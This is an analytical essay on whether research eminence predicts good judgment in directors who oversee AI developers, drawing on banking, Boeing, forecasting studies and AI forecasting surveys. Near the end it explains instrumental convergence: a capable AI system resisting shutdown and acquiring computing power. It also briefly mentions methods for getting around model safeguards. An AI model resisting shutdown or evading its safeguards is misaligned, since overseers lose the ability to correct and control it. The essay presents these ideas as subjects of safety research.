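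Selection could also make experts look good. A cautious, well-run bank may find it easier to keep experienced directors for many years, and that alone might produce the result about long service. Researchers can allow for a bank's size and type of business, but its appetite for risk is harder to observe. Minton and colleagues checked whether their findings arose because powerful chief executives pick experts who will approve whatever they propose, and concluded that this was not the explanation. A more convincing test would use board changes unrelated to the bank's strategy, such as a director reaching compulsory retirement age.

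If the correlation in the study by Minton and colleagues is at least partly causal, it should worry anyone who treats expertise as a safeguard. The researchers think the experts supported the extra risk, and that doing so was reasonable for shareholders at the time. Shareholders gain when a bank's bets succeed, but taxpayers may bear part of the loss when they fail. An AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position. A director who understands models well might use that knowledge to help the company release more of them sooner, especially if the director is attached to the field or owns shares.

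However, a bank director's financial expertise usually comes from a career of making money by taking risks, while a machine learning professor's research record is weak evidence of whether they seek or avoid risk. Banks also had earlier crises to learn from, and their losses show up in their accounts. No AI developer has yet been through a disaster large enough to allow a similar comparison of boards, and there are far too few developers for the comparison to mean much.

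The result about long service would be hard to apply for now, because two of the four trustees who oversee Anthropic joined in the second half of 2026. Long service may also make it harder for directors to refuse executives they have known for ten years.

Banks have faced the same shortage of people who are both expert and independent. In *Boards of Banks*, Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2025) found that bank directors in 90 countries between 2000 and 2020 were highly independent but had little previous experience of banking. If an industry as old and large as banking has mostly ended up with independent outsiders, AI developers will probably struggle to find many directors who are both expert and independent.

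### The Boeing settlement

What can go wrong at Boeing more closely resembles what can go wrong at an AI developer. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then sued the directors, alleging that the board had no proper system for monitoring aircraft safety and had ignored the warning of the first crash. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid by the directors' insurers, and changes to how the board works. The directors admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order and Final Judgment* (2022).

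Boeing had to elect one more director with expertise in "aviation/aerospace, engineering, or product safety oversight" within a year, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing directors agree to $237.5 million settlement over 737 MAX safety*. It also had to keep at least three directors with such knowledge or experience. At the hearing, the shareholders' lawyer told the judge that two directors already met the description.

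Under the settlement, a director could qualify through either engineering or safety. An engineer who had spent a career making aircraft cheaper to build would qualify without ever having worked on safety. Someone who had overseen the safety of medical devices might qualify without knowing anything about aircraft. If an AI developer's requirement for directors used the same wording, it would let in a researcher who had only ever made models more capable.

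One shareholder, Walter Ryan, thought the settlement's terms were too loose and wanted a director certified to fly Boeing's most advanced aircraft. His lawyer argued that the crashes would not have happened if someone who had flown the 737 MAX, or at least its simulator, had been reporting to the board. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court* (2022), the judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, asked why better reports from pilots and engineers would not achieve the same thing. She pointed out that boards are legally expected to have a reporting system, but directors are not required to have the technical expertise themselves. The shareholders' lawyer, Joel Friedlander, defended the settlement's expertise requirement by asking whether directors who receive such reports "really understand the significance of them". Zurn approved the settlement and thought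 it unclear whether a pilot would be a better choice.

Both concerns seem right, and the settlement addressed them. Besides the directors, it required the chief aerospace safety officer to report to the full board at least twice a year. It also created an ombudsperson, a neutral official with whom Boeing employees doing safety work on behalf of the aviation regulator could raise concerns in confidence. An AI developer's board needs the same two channels, because even a technically fluent director can't weigh engineers' doubts about a test without hearing them.

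The Boeing settlement doesn't show that the new directors made aircraft safer. It covers one company, with no similar company for comparison, and Boeing changed many other things after the crashes. In January 2024, less than two years after the judgment, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. That doesn't prove the directors were useless, since they may have prevented other accidents. But Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, was an aerospace engineer, so technical knowledge at the top had not been enough to prevent them.

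Unlike AI, aviation also has a regulator that certifies each type of aircraft and investigators who have spent decades working out why aircraft crash. Boeing could look for a director with 30 years in aviation safety, but hardly anyone has spent even ten years testing large language models for dangerous abilities.

### Experts as leaders

The most favorable evidence for expertise comes from research on leaders. Amanda Goodall, a management researcher in London, became interested in the subject after working with two university presidents. She recalled that one was a highly cited researcher who concentrated on hiring great scholars, while the other had given up research early and seemed less interested in it (Goodall, 2013).

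Goodall counted the lifetime citations of the presidents of the world's top 100 universities, adjusted the counts for discipline because citation rates vary widely between fields, and compared them with each university's place in a 2004 world ranking. The higher a university ranked, the more citations its president tended to have. The pattern also held among American universities alone and among British ones, according to Times Higher Education's *Captains of the academic enterprise*. The same article describes her evidence that star basketball players became the best coaches in America's top league.

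Her study of hospitals found something similar. She looked at the 100 top-ranked US hospitals in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders, and heart care. According to a summary by City, University of London, her employer at the time, quality scores were about 25% higher at hospitals run by doctors than at those run by general managers.

This is the best support in any of these fields for choosing people by their research records, and citations are what a selector at an AI developer would be tempted to count. But famous universities can attract famous scholars, and the best hospitals may prefer doctors. The American Association for Physician Leadership might be expected to welcome the hospital result, but according to an article it published, the result does not prove that doctors make better leaders. Goodall's later work on universities is somewhat more persuasive because it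 follows them over time. Their research tended to improve after they appointed an accomplished scholar as president. But a university that had already decided to invest in research might choose such a president as part of the plan, so the appointment may not have caused the improvement.

Leading an organization is also a different job from overseeing one. A university president decides whom to hire and what to spend money on, and years of research probably help with recognizing good work and winning the respect of other researchers. An outside director of an AI developer hires almost nobody below the chief executive. The director mostly questions other people's plans and sometimes stops them, and research talent may not help much with that.

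It also matters which outcomes the experts improved. Goodall's scholars led universities that did better research. The equivalent for an AI developer would be better models, which a chief executive with a strong research record may well deliver. Hospital quality scores are closer to a safety committee's concerns, since they partly reflect how many patients survive. But the doctors in that study ran their hospitals full time and had the power to change the staff's daily work, which a safety committee member does not have.

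## Whether standing in a field predicts accurate judgment

Researchers have tested whether eminent experts judge more accurately than less eminent ones by asking them questions they could not look up and scoring the answers. The experts worked in fields such as medicine, ecology and economics, and none were acting as directors, so this evidence also applies to AI developers only by analogy. These studies improve on those of banks and audit committees because they measure each person's judgment directly, not a company's results.

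### Scoring a forecast

For events that either happen or don't, a common measure is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(forecast − outcome)²

A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the events. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and lower is better.

Suppose people forecast ten events and six of them happen. A forecaster who says 90% every time scores

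(6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.33

while one who says 60% every time scores

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

Someone who knows nothing about a subject can answer 50% to every yes-or-no question and get a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. An expert who averages more than 0.25 has therefore done worse than that person.

The forecaster who always says 60% is perfectly calibrated but not very useful, because the forecasts don't indicate which six of the ten events will happen. Someone who gave 80% to the six that happened and 30% to the four that didn't would have a Brier score of 0.06. The Brier score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

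In many studies, researchers ask people to estimate quantities, such as the number of infected animals in a region, and measure how far each person's best guess is from the truth. They may also ask for a range that the person is, say, 80% sure contains the answer. If the person is well calibrated, about 80% of such ranges will contain the answer.

### Comparing experts with one another

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested 123 experts in fields such as epidemiology, ecology and animal health, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, the participants privately rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on questions about their subject. Each person then answered five to ten questions alone, discussed the answers with the group, and answered again in private.

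Participants largely agreed on who the best experts were, even in workshops where most of them had never met. They gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience in all six workshops, and clearly favored people with more publications in two.

These ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship and, here, a positive number means that the more respected experts were more accurate. In the six workshops, the correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 before the discussion and from −0.12 to 0.47 after it. None was statistically significant, so chance alone could plausibly have produced each of them.

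However, each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, so even a fairly strong relationship could have failed this test. When the workshops are weighted by size, the more respected experts tended to be more accurate, with an average correlation of about 0.18 in both rounds. With a correlation of that size, the more respected of two experts would be the more accurate one roughly 56% of the time. Respect may therefore be slightly informative, but choosing experts by it would be little better than choosing at random.

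Eminence didn't improve accuracy in a larger test by DellaVigna and Pope (2016), *Predicting Experimental Results*. They had almost 10,000 online workers press two keys alternately for points for ten minutes, each under one of 18 sets of instructions. Some workers earned a bonus for each 100 points, for example, and others earned money for a charity. They then showed 208 academic experts, mostly economists and psychologists, the average scores under three sets of instructions and asked them to predict the other 15. The typical expert was off by 169 points, or about 8% of the average score.

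Associate and full professors did slightly worse than assistant professors, and PhD students did about as well as the assistant professors. Experts with more citations were also less accurate, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once DellaVigna and Pope allowed for rank and field. The experts had expected their most cited colleagues to do best. Having written a paper on the subject of a treatment, such as charitable giving, didn't help either, and DellaVigna and Pope could rule out a benefit of more than 8 points. Famous professors don't seem to have completed the survey any faster or less carefully than the others.

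Citations might still help in deciding how much weight to give each person's opinion when a group has to reach one estimate. Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang (2008), in *On the performance of social network and likelihood-based expert weighting schemes*, tested this on seven sets of estimates that experts had made in the 1990s for models of nuclear accidents. Each set came from four to eight experts and included some questions whose answers could be checked. Cooke and his colleagues combined the opinions in three ways, giving everyone equal weight, giving more weight to experts whom the other panel members cited more, or giving more weight to experts who had done well on the checkable questions.

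Weighting by citations beat equal weighting in four of the seven sets. The two largest improvements came from the same eight experts, who estimated how radioactive material settles on the ground with and without rain, so they are not really separate successes. Weighting by citations did badly in the set on the early health effects of radiation. If its combined estimates had been well calibrated, errors so large would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time, compared with 9% for the equally weighted estimates. Weighting by tested accuracy did best in all seven sets, but it had an unfair advantage because the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results.

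Cooke later concluded more firmly in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. He was summarizing 49 more recent studies with 530 experts, which also showed that some experts are better than others. He and his colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that any remaining differences between "experts" were due to luck. If luck alone explained the real differences, then in about 15 of the 49 studies the real best expert would have beaten the best shuffled "expert" in at least 70% of the shuffles, but this happened in 31 studies.

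Among cancer researchers, general standing and specialized knowledge had opposite relationships with accuracy. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 of them how likely other laboratories were to get the same results when repeating certain published experiments on mice. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again find a statistically significant effect. None of the five repeats with available results succeeded. Across these forecasts and others about the size of the effects, the researchers' average Brier score was 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

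Researchers with a higher h-index were somewhat more accurate, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.15. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) Researchers tended to do worse on experiments close to their own work. Their average score for predicting statistical significance, where higher is worse, was 0.61 on those experiments and 0.52 on the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also more optimistic about research in their own area.

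Both findings are hard to interpret because every repeat failed. A person who gave each repeat a 10% chance of success out of general pessimism would have scored 0.01. The researchers with a high h-index may have been able to tell strong experiments from weak ones, or they may only have been more skeptical in general. Optimism about one's own specialty would be a worrying trait in a director who votes on releases, but five failed repeats are weak evidence that specialists have it.

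### Comparing experts with other people

Experts' predictions look much better when compared with the general public's. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (2026), Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues asked 127 economics professors in Germany and a representative sample of 1,024 German adults to predict the results of a survey about school spending. In one version of the survey, 77% of respondents wanted the government to spend more. The professors' average prediction was 65% and the public's was 47%. In another version, respondents were told how much the government already spent, and in a third they could click to find out. Across the three versions, the professors' average prediction was off by about 14 percentage points and the public's by about 27.

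Some of this advantage probably came from background knowledge. The professors' average estimate of current spending was €7,646 per student, close to the true figure of €7,300, while the public's was €4,684. But giving people a relevant fact didn't close the gap. When Grewenig and colleagues told another group of about 1,000 adults that 78% of respondents had favored more spending in a similar survey a year earlier, the group still predicted only 53% on average. This is a reason to doubt that a briefing can enable a director without technical fluency to judge as well as someone who knows the field, though predicting survey results is very different from judging a safety report.

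Professors who specialized in the economics of education did no better than other economists. But only about ten of the professors had published in that field, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

There is also some evidence that having published predicts better judgment. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperatures and the density of a coral-eating starfish. Of these, 54 had published at least one scientific paper or technical report, and 22 had not. The published group was better calibrated. The ranges given by the typical published participant contained the true answer about 15 percentage points more often than those given by the typical unpublished one.

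The number of publications made no difference to calibration. Hemming and colleagues also compared participants by age, nationality, employer and several other characteristics, and with so many comparisons, one or two differences could easily appear by chance. Still, the result is what one would expect if people learn something useful from doing some research and much less from doing more.

In the largest collection of forecasts, academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but academics who worked in the relevant field were no more accurate than those who didn't. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed 53,298 predictions about 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. The forecasts came from more than 4,700 people, according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, the website that collected them.

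Experts don't always predict better than the public. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023), 86 teams of social scientists predicted American trends such as life satisfaction and political polarization, month by month for a year. Across the 12 trends, they were no more accurate on average than 802 members of the public, or than simple methods such as assuming that a trend would return to its past average. The year began in May 2020, so the pandemic may have made it unusually hard to predict. Across this tournament and a second one, teams were more accurate if a member had published on the trend, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

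### Having expertise and ranking experts

Most of these results would make sense if accurate judgment depends on knowledge that nearly everyone in a field shares. An economics professor and a colleague with a tenth of the citations both have a fair idea of what governments spend on schools, but many members of the public don't. If so, a research record can separate people who know the field from people who don't, but it doesn't show which experts have the best judgment. Scientists earn citations mostly for discoveries and useful methods, and a person can be very good at producing those while being overconfident about other things.

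In the experiment with the two keys, undergraduates predicted scores somewhat less accurately than the academic experts, business students did worse, and online workers did much worse. But DellaVigna and Pope found that all three groups were about as good as the experts at putting the 15 treatments in the right order. The online workers' average forecasts ranked the treatments better than the experts' did. The workers' main mistake was guessing consistently too low.

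The experts' advantage in DellaVigna and Pope's study was a sense of scale, which is valuable on a safety committee. Knowing that one model is riskier than another is useful, but the committee's vote may depend on whether the riskier one has a 0.1% or a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The experts could draw on years of reading about similar experiments, but nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters from which to learn how large a typical risk is.

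Standing does so little to distinguish experts partly because the comparison leaves out people who have none. Nearly all of DellaVigna and Pope's 208 experts came from the programs and guest lists of academic conferences, so even the least eminent had a place in the field. Comparing them with each other can't show how much worse they would have done with no training. People choosing a director often face the same limit, because everyone on their shortlist is already accomplished. By then, they have probably learned most of what research records can show about judgment.

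This supports using a research record as a minimum requirement. A selector could reasonably want evidence that at least some directors know the field, whether from publications, engineering work or an examination like the one described earlier. But these studies give little reason to prefer a candidate with 30,000 citations over one with 3,000.

Past accuracy is a better guide than standing in a field. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, experts who were 100 points more accurate on one particular treatment were about 9 points more accurate on the others, and for non-experts the figure was 30 points. DellaVigna and Pope used such measures, along with people's effort and confidence, to pick out the most promising fifth of the undergraduates and PhD students, and this group beat the academic experts by 15%. Among the social scientists who predicted American trends, teams that did well in the first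 tournament also tended to do well in the second for 11 of the 12 trends.

The way people reason may also affect how accurately they judge research. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) had 25 participants predict whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. Wintle and colleagues connect this with a long-running study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that experts' accuracy depended on how they thought and not on their professional background or status. The evidence from the 2023 study is tentative because the researchers developed their measure of reasoning while doing the research.

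Confidence is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy. On the prediction platform and among the cancer researchers, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Among the German professors, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. This matters for interviews, where a candidate who gives firm answers may seem more competent than one who keeps saying "it depends".

### Feedback and rare disasters

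Some experts do improve with experience. Burgman and colleagues give weather forecasters as an example and attribute their skill to feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow knows by the next evening whether it rained. The feedback concerns the forecaster's own prediction, the outcome is rarely in dispute, and the forecaster can learn from another forecast the next day. Burgman and colleagues warn against assuming that experience helps as much in fields where feedback is slow or ambiguous.

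Directors who judge releases get very little feedback. Wintle and colleagues gave each participant 25 findings to assess because earlier work had shown that Brier scores are unstable with fewer than about 20 questions. A committee that votes on four major releases a year would need five years to make 20 judgments, while a weather forecaster can make that many in three weeks.

Even then, the scores could be misleading if disasters are rare. Suppose each release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. One director correctly says 5% each time, and another says 1%. Ten releases in a row have about a 60% chance of going well (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). If they do, the first director's Brier score will be 0.0025 and the second's will be 0.0001. The director who underestimated the danger by a factor of five will have the better record, and colleagues may see the other as an alarmist. It would take 59 releases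 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

A machine learning researcher who expects a new training method to improve a model's test scores can often test this within days or weeks. After many years of such feedback, the researcher may be very good at predicting the results of experiments. But the experiments give hardly any feedback on whether a released model will help someone build a weapon, so there is no strong reason to expect the researcher to be as good at predicting that. There is more direct evidence on how well AI researchers have predicted progress and risk in their own field.

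Directors can get a different sort of feedback from each other. In all six of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved after people compared their estimates and questioned each other's reasons. The average of a group's final answers was about as good as its most respected member's answers, or better. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, averaging just five experts' forecasts reduced the typical error from 169 points to 114.

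A board could use the procedure from these workshops. Before a release vote, each director would privately write down an estimate of the probability that the model will cause serious harm. The directors would then compare their numbers, discuss the differences and write down a second estimate. This would make it harder for them to defer to the most eminent director, who may be no more accurate than the rest.

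The directors could also forecast smaller, more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will get around a model's safeguards within a month of its launch, or whether independent testers will find a dangerous ability that the staff missed. If they made 20 such forecasts a year, their scores would soon be informative. It is less clear how well good scores on common problems would predict accuracy about disasters that have never happened.

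## How machine learning researchers have judged AI progress and risk

AI researchers have made many small forecasts of this kind about their own field, and some can now be scored. They made them in questionnaires rather than in votes on releases, but because the forecasts were about AI, they are more direct evidence than the studies of ecologists and economists.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were either experts or people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, known as superforecasters. They answered 172 questions, from how well AI would do on certain tests within a few years to whether humanity would survive until 2100.

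The organizers picked 80 experts from hundreds of applicants and sorted them by publications and work history. Only 32 were AI experts. The rest specialized in nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks generally. Those 32 were the "domain experts" on AI questions. Some were well-published researchers from leading laboratories, but the organizers had also recruited through blogs, Twitter and groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of all the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which counts AI among the main threats to humanity. The AI experts had therefore probably thought more about AI risk than most machine learning researchers had.

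By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
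| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts gave these outcomes about a 25% chance, and the superforecasters gave them about 10%. This fits Kolter's recollection that few people in machine learning saw the present explosion coming.

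To see how strongly this favors the experts, divide their probability by the superforecasters' for each outcome. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

The four results are only modest evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. The same advance in language models lay behind all of them, so they are closer to one observation, with a ratio of between 2 and 4, than to four. If they were independent, the ratio of 65 would be strong evidence.

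The AI experts may also have been optimistic about their own technology. Climate experts in the tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. There were only nine climate experts, and they were different people from the AI experts. Specialists in both fields expected more progress than the generalist superforecasters did, and this happened to be right for AI but not for climate technology.

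Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at about the tournament's 3rd percentile. As in the studies outside AI, knowing something about the subject mattered a good deal, but specializing in it added little. The typical participant also failed to beat two mechanical rules: predicting no change and extending the existing trend.

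The institute had hoped these results would show whose long-run forecasts to believe. The median AI expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster had given 0.38%. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the results gave little reason to believe the more worried forecasters over the less worried ones, or the reverse.

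In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two sides had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

### The Riemann hypothesis and other recent tests

The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, technical staff at frontier AI developers, economists and policy researchers. These experts are much more like the people a board might consider than the tournament's experts were.

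In August and September 2025, 277 of the panel's experts, 63 of them computer scientists, estimated the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven famous mathematics problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The computer scientists' forecasts were much like those of the other experts, the superforecasters and the public.

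About fourteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

The experts' near-term numbers are close to what one would get by ignoring AI altogether. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate simply continued, the chance of another solution between the survey and the end of 2027, and between the survey and the end of 2030, would be

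1 − e^(−2.3/25) ≈ 0.09 and 1 − e^(−5.3/25) ≈ 0.19

This may be a coincidence, but many people with low forecasts argued from the historical rate. Many with high forecasts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. People with low forecasts generally ignored this statement or dismissed it as the sort of thing companies say. The skeptics were further from the truth in this case, even though the problem that was solved was a different one, but a director should usually be skeptical of an executive's predictions.

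In the experts' defense, things with a 10% chance do happen, so one such event can't show that a forecaster is badly calibrated. The Clay Institute also waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize, which led some forecasters to treat the early dates as nearly impossible however good AI became. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 and another quarter gave 10% or less, so somebody who consulted a computer scientist would have got very different answers depending on which one they asked.

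The panel also underestimated progress on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on its hard section would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score predicted for 2030 soon after the survey closed. It did so by solving five of only 15 problems, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds.

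In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon, the longest software task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The forecasts used the version that requires an 80% success rate. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5, and the public expected 3. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. That was above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two.

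In the same survey, superforecasters expected models to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037. In 2022, the AI experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters. Any advantage the experts had over good generalists in forecasting AI progress may therefore have been temporary, perhaps because generalists have since paid much more attention to AI.

### Forecasting dangers as well as test scores

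A different group predicted recent progress roughly correctly. Epoch AI analyzed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most found the survey through X or a newsletter about AI. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in the field, but most of those had five years or less, which means few can have had long research records. The respondents were also unusually worried. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every human task would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

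Forecasters' median predictions for five tests of AI ability were mostly close to the actual results. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where they predicted 62% and the best model scored 82%. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

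They did less well on danger. OpenAI was then rating its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, and the survey asked whether the ratings would rise. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for these forecasts is

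(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than always answering 50%.

Three questions are far too few to draw a conclusion from, and the ratings were OpenAI's own judgments, not observed harms. But the forecasts were furthest off on the question closest to what a safety committee has to decide. Many forecasters doubted that a model could devise a truly new kind of weapon, and they seem to have been right. But they overlooked that the rating could also rise if a model gave meaningful help to a person with only basic training. Neither general worry about AI nor skill at predicting test scores led them to expect this danger.

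### Predicting experiments

Researchers might be good at predicting experiments even if they struggle to forecast their field's progress, because experiments give them quick feedback. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested 25 researchers in natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text. Each researcher read pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and judged which had worked better on a set of benchmarks. Five researchers judged each of 45 pairs. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and 68% had published on their assigned topic.

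The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as tossing a coin. Using only the most accurate researcher on each topic raised this to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those researchers by their scores on the same pairs, so luck inflates that figure. Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the language model GPT-4.1 on the results of older papers and gave it a tool for finding relevant ones. It was right for 64.4% of the pairs.

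With 45 pairs, the margin of error on the researchers' result is about 15 percentage points, so they may have been somewhat better or worse than chance. The task was also harder than telling a promising idea from a hopeless one, because both ideas in a pair had been good enough to appear in a paper. The researchers often went wrong by preferring the more mathematically complicated idea. A director with the same habit might be too easily impressed by a sophisticated safeguard.

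Researchers can usually run an experiment instead of guessing its result, and designing a good experiment and learning from it is a different skill from prediction. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared 24 human experts with AI models on eight machine learning problems. The experts and the models decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing time as the best human on each problem to reach a comparable result. The estimate is rough, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient. The study did not score predictions, but its result suggests that boards will be able to get some of a good experimenter's skill from AI without appointing an experimenter.

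This evidence is a reason to distrust a researcher's claim that a new, untested safeguard will work, but it doesn't show that experienced researchers are bad at reading safety reports.

### What researchers know about arguments for risk

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts about their knowledge of safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended or to reduce the harm they can do. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) This knowledge matters because people can only weigh arguments they have come across. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% responded. People who already cared about safety may have been more likely to reply, or people who wanted to object to the whole subject may have been.

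The respondents rated how well they knew eight concepts, four from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. The table gives the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | All experts | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem (getting AI to pursue human values and interests reliably) | 33% | 30% |
| Scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that becomes more capable than people) | 58% | 63% |
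| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed) | 77% | 80% |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0% | 0% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% | 0% |
| Empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data) | 43% | 26% |
| Markov random fields (a way to represent how uncertain quantities depend on each other) | 41% | 44% |

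Instrumental convergence is the most important of these for a director. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. Suppose one system's goal is to cure a disease and another's is to win at chess. Each is more likely to succeed if it stays on and has more computing power, so each has a reason to resist being switched off and to acquire more computers, although nobody gave it those aims. If the idea is right, a harmless goal is not enough to make a capable system safe. Whether real systems reason this way depends on how people train them, and researchers use safety tests partly to check for it.

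The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. The main text gives 21% as the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. The table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it, and more must have heard the name. So most of the experts lacked a working knowledge of the idea, but it was less obscure than the abstract suggests.

The groups also differed in how worried they were. Field asked them to rate the statement "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The last two groups were only slightly skeptical of the risks on average. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

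The survey included very few safety researchers. Their reported share, 9.3%, would be about ten of the 111 respondents. But the groups' shares fit a total of 86 people better, which would make eight safety researchers, and the safety researchers' average ratings are all consistent with a group of seven. Most of them had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship on AI safety, the same program that supported Field's research. Their average can hardly represent safety researchers in general.

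People who knew the safety concepts better tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI systems off if they behave badly, compared with 41% of the others. Knowing about instrumental convergence was more weakly linked to rejecting the claim that risks are overstated. The correlation was 0.23, which would account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05).

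Field suggests that much skepticism may come from not knowing the safety research. This is possible, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so the worry may come first. Field's experiment gives the explanation little support. Respondents read either one of three short warnings about technology or a short, ordinary news article about AI, and then rated the statements again. Their views barely changed, and Field could not show that the warnings had any effect. However, a few minutes' reading is a weak test, and serious study might change views more.

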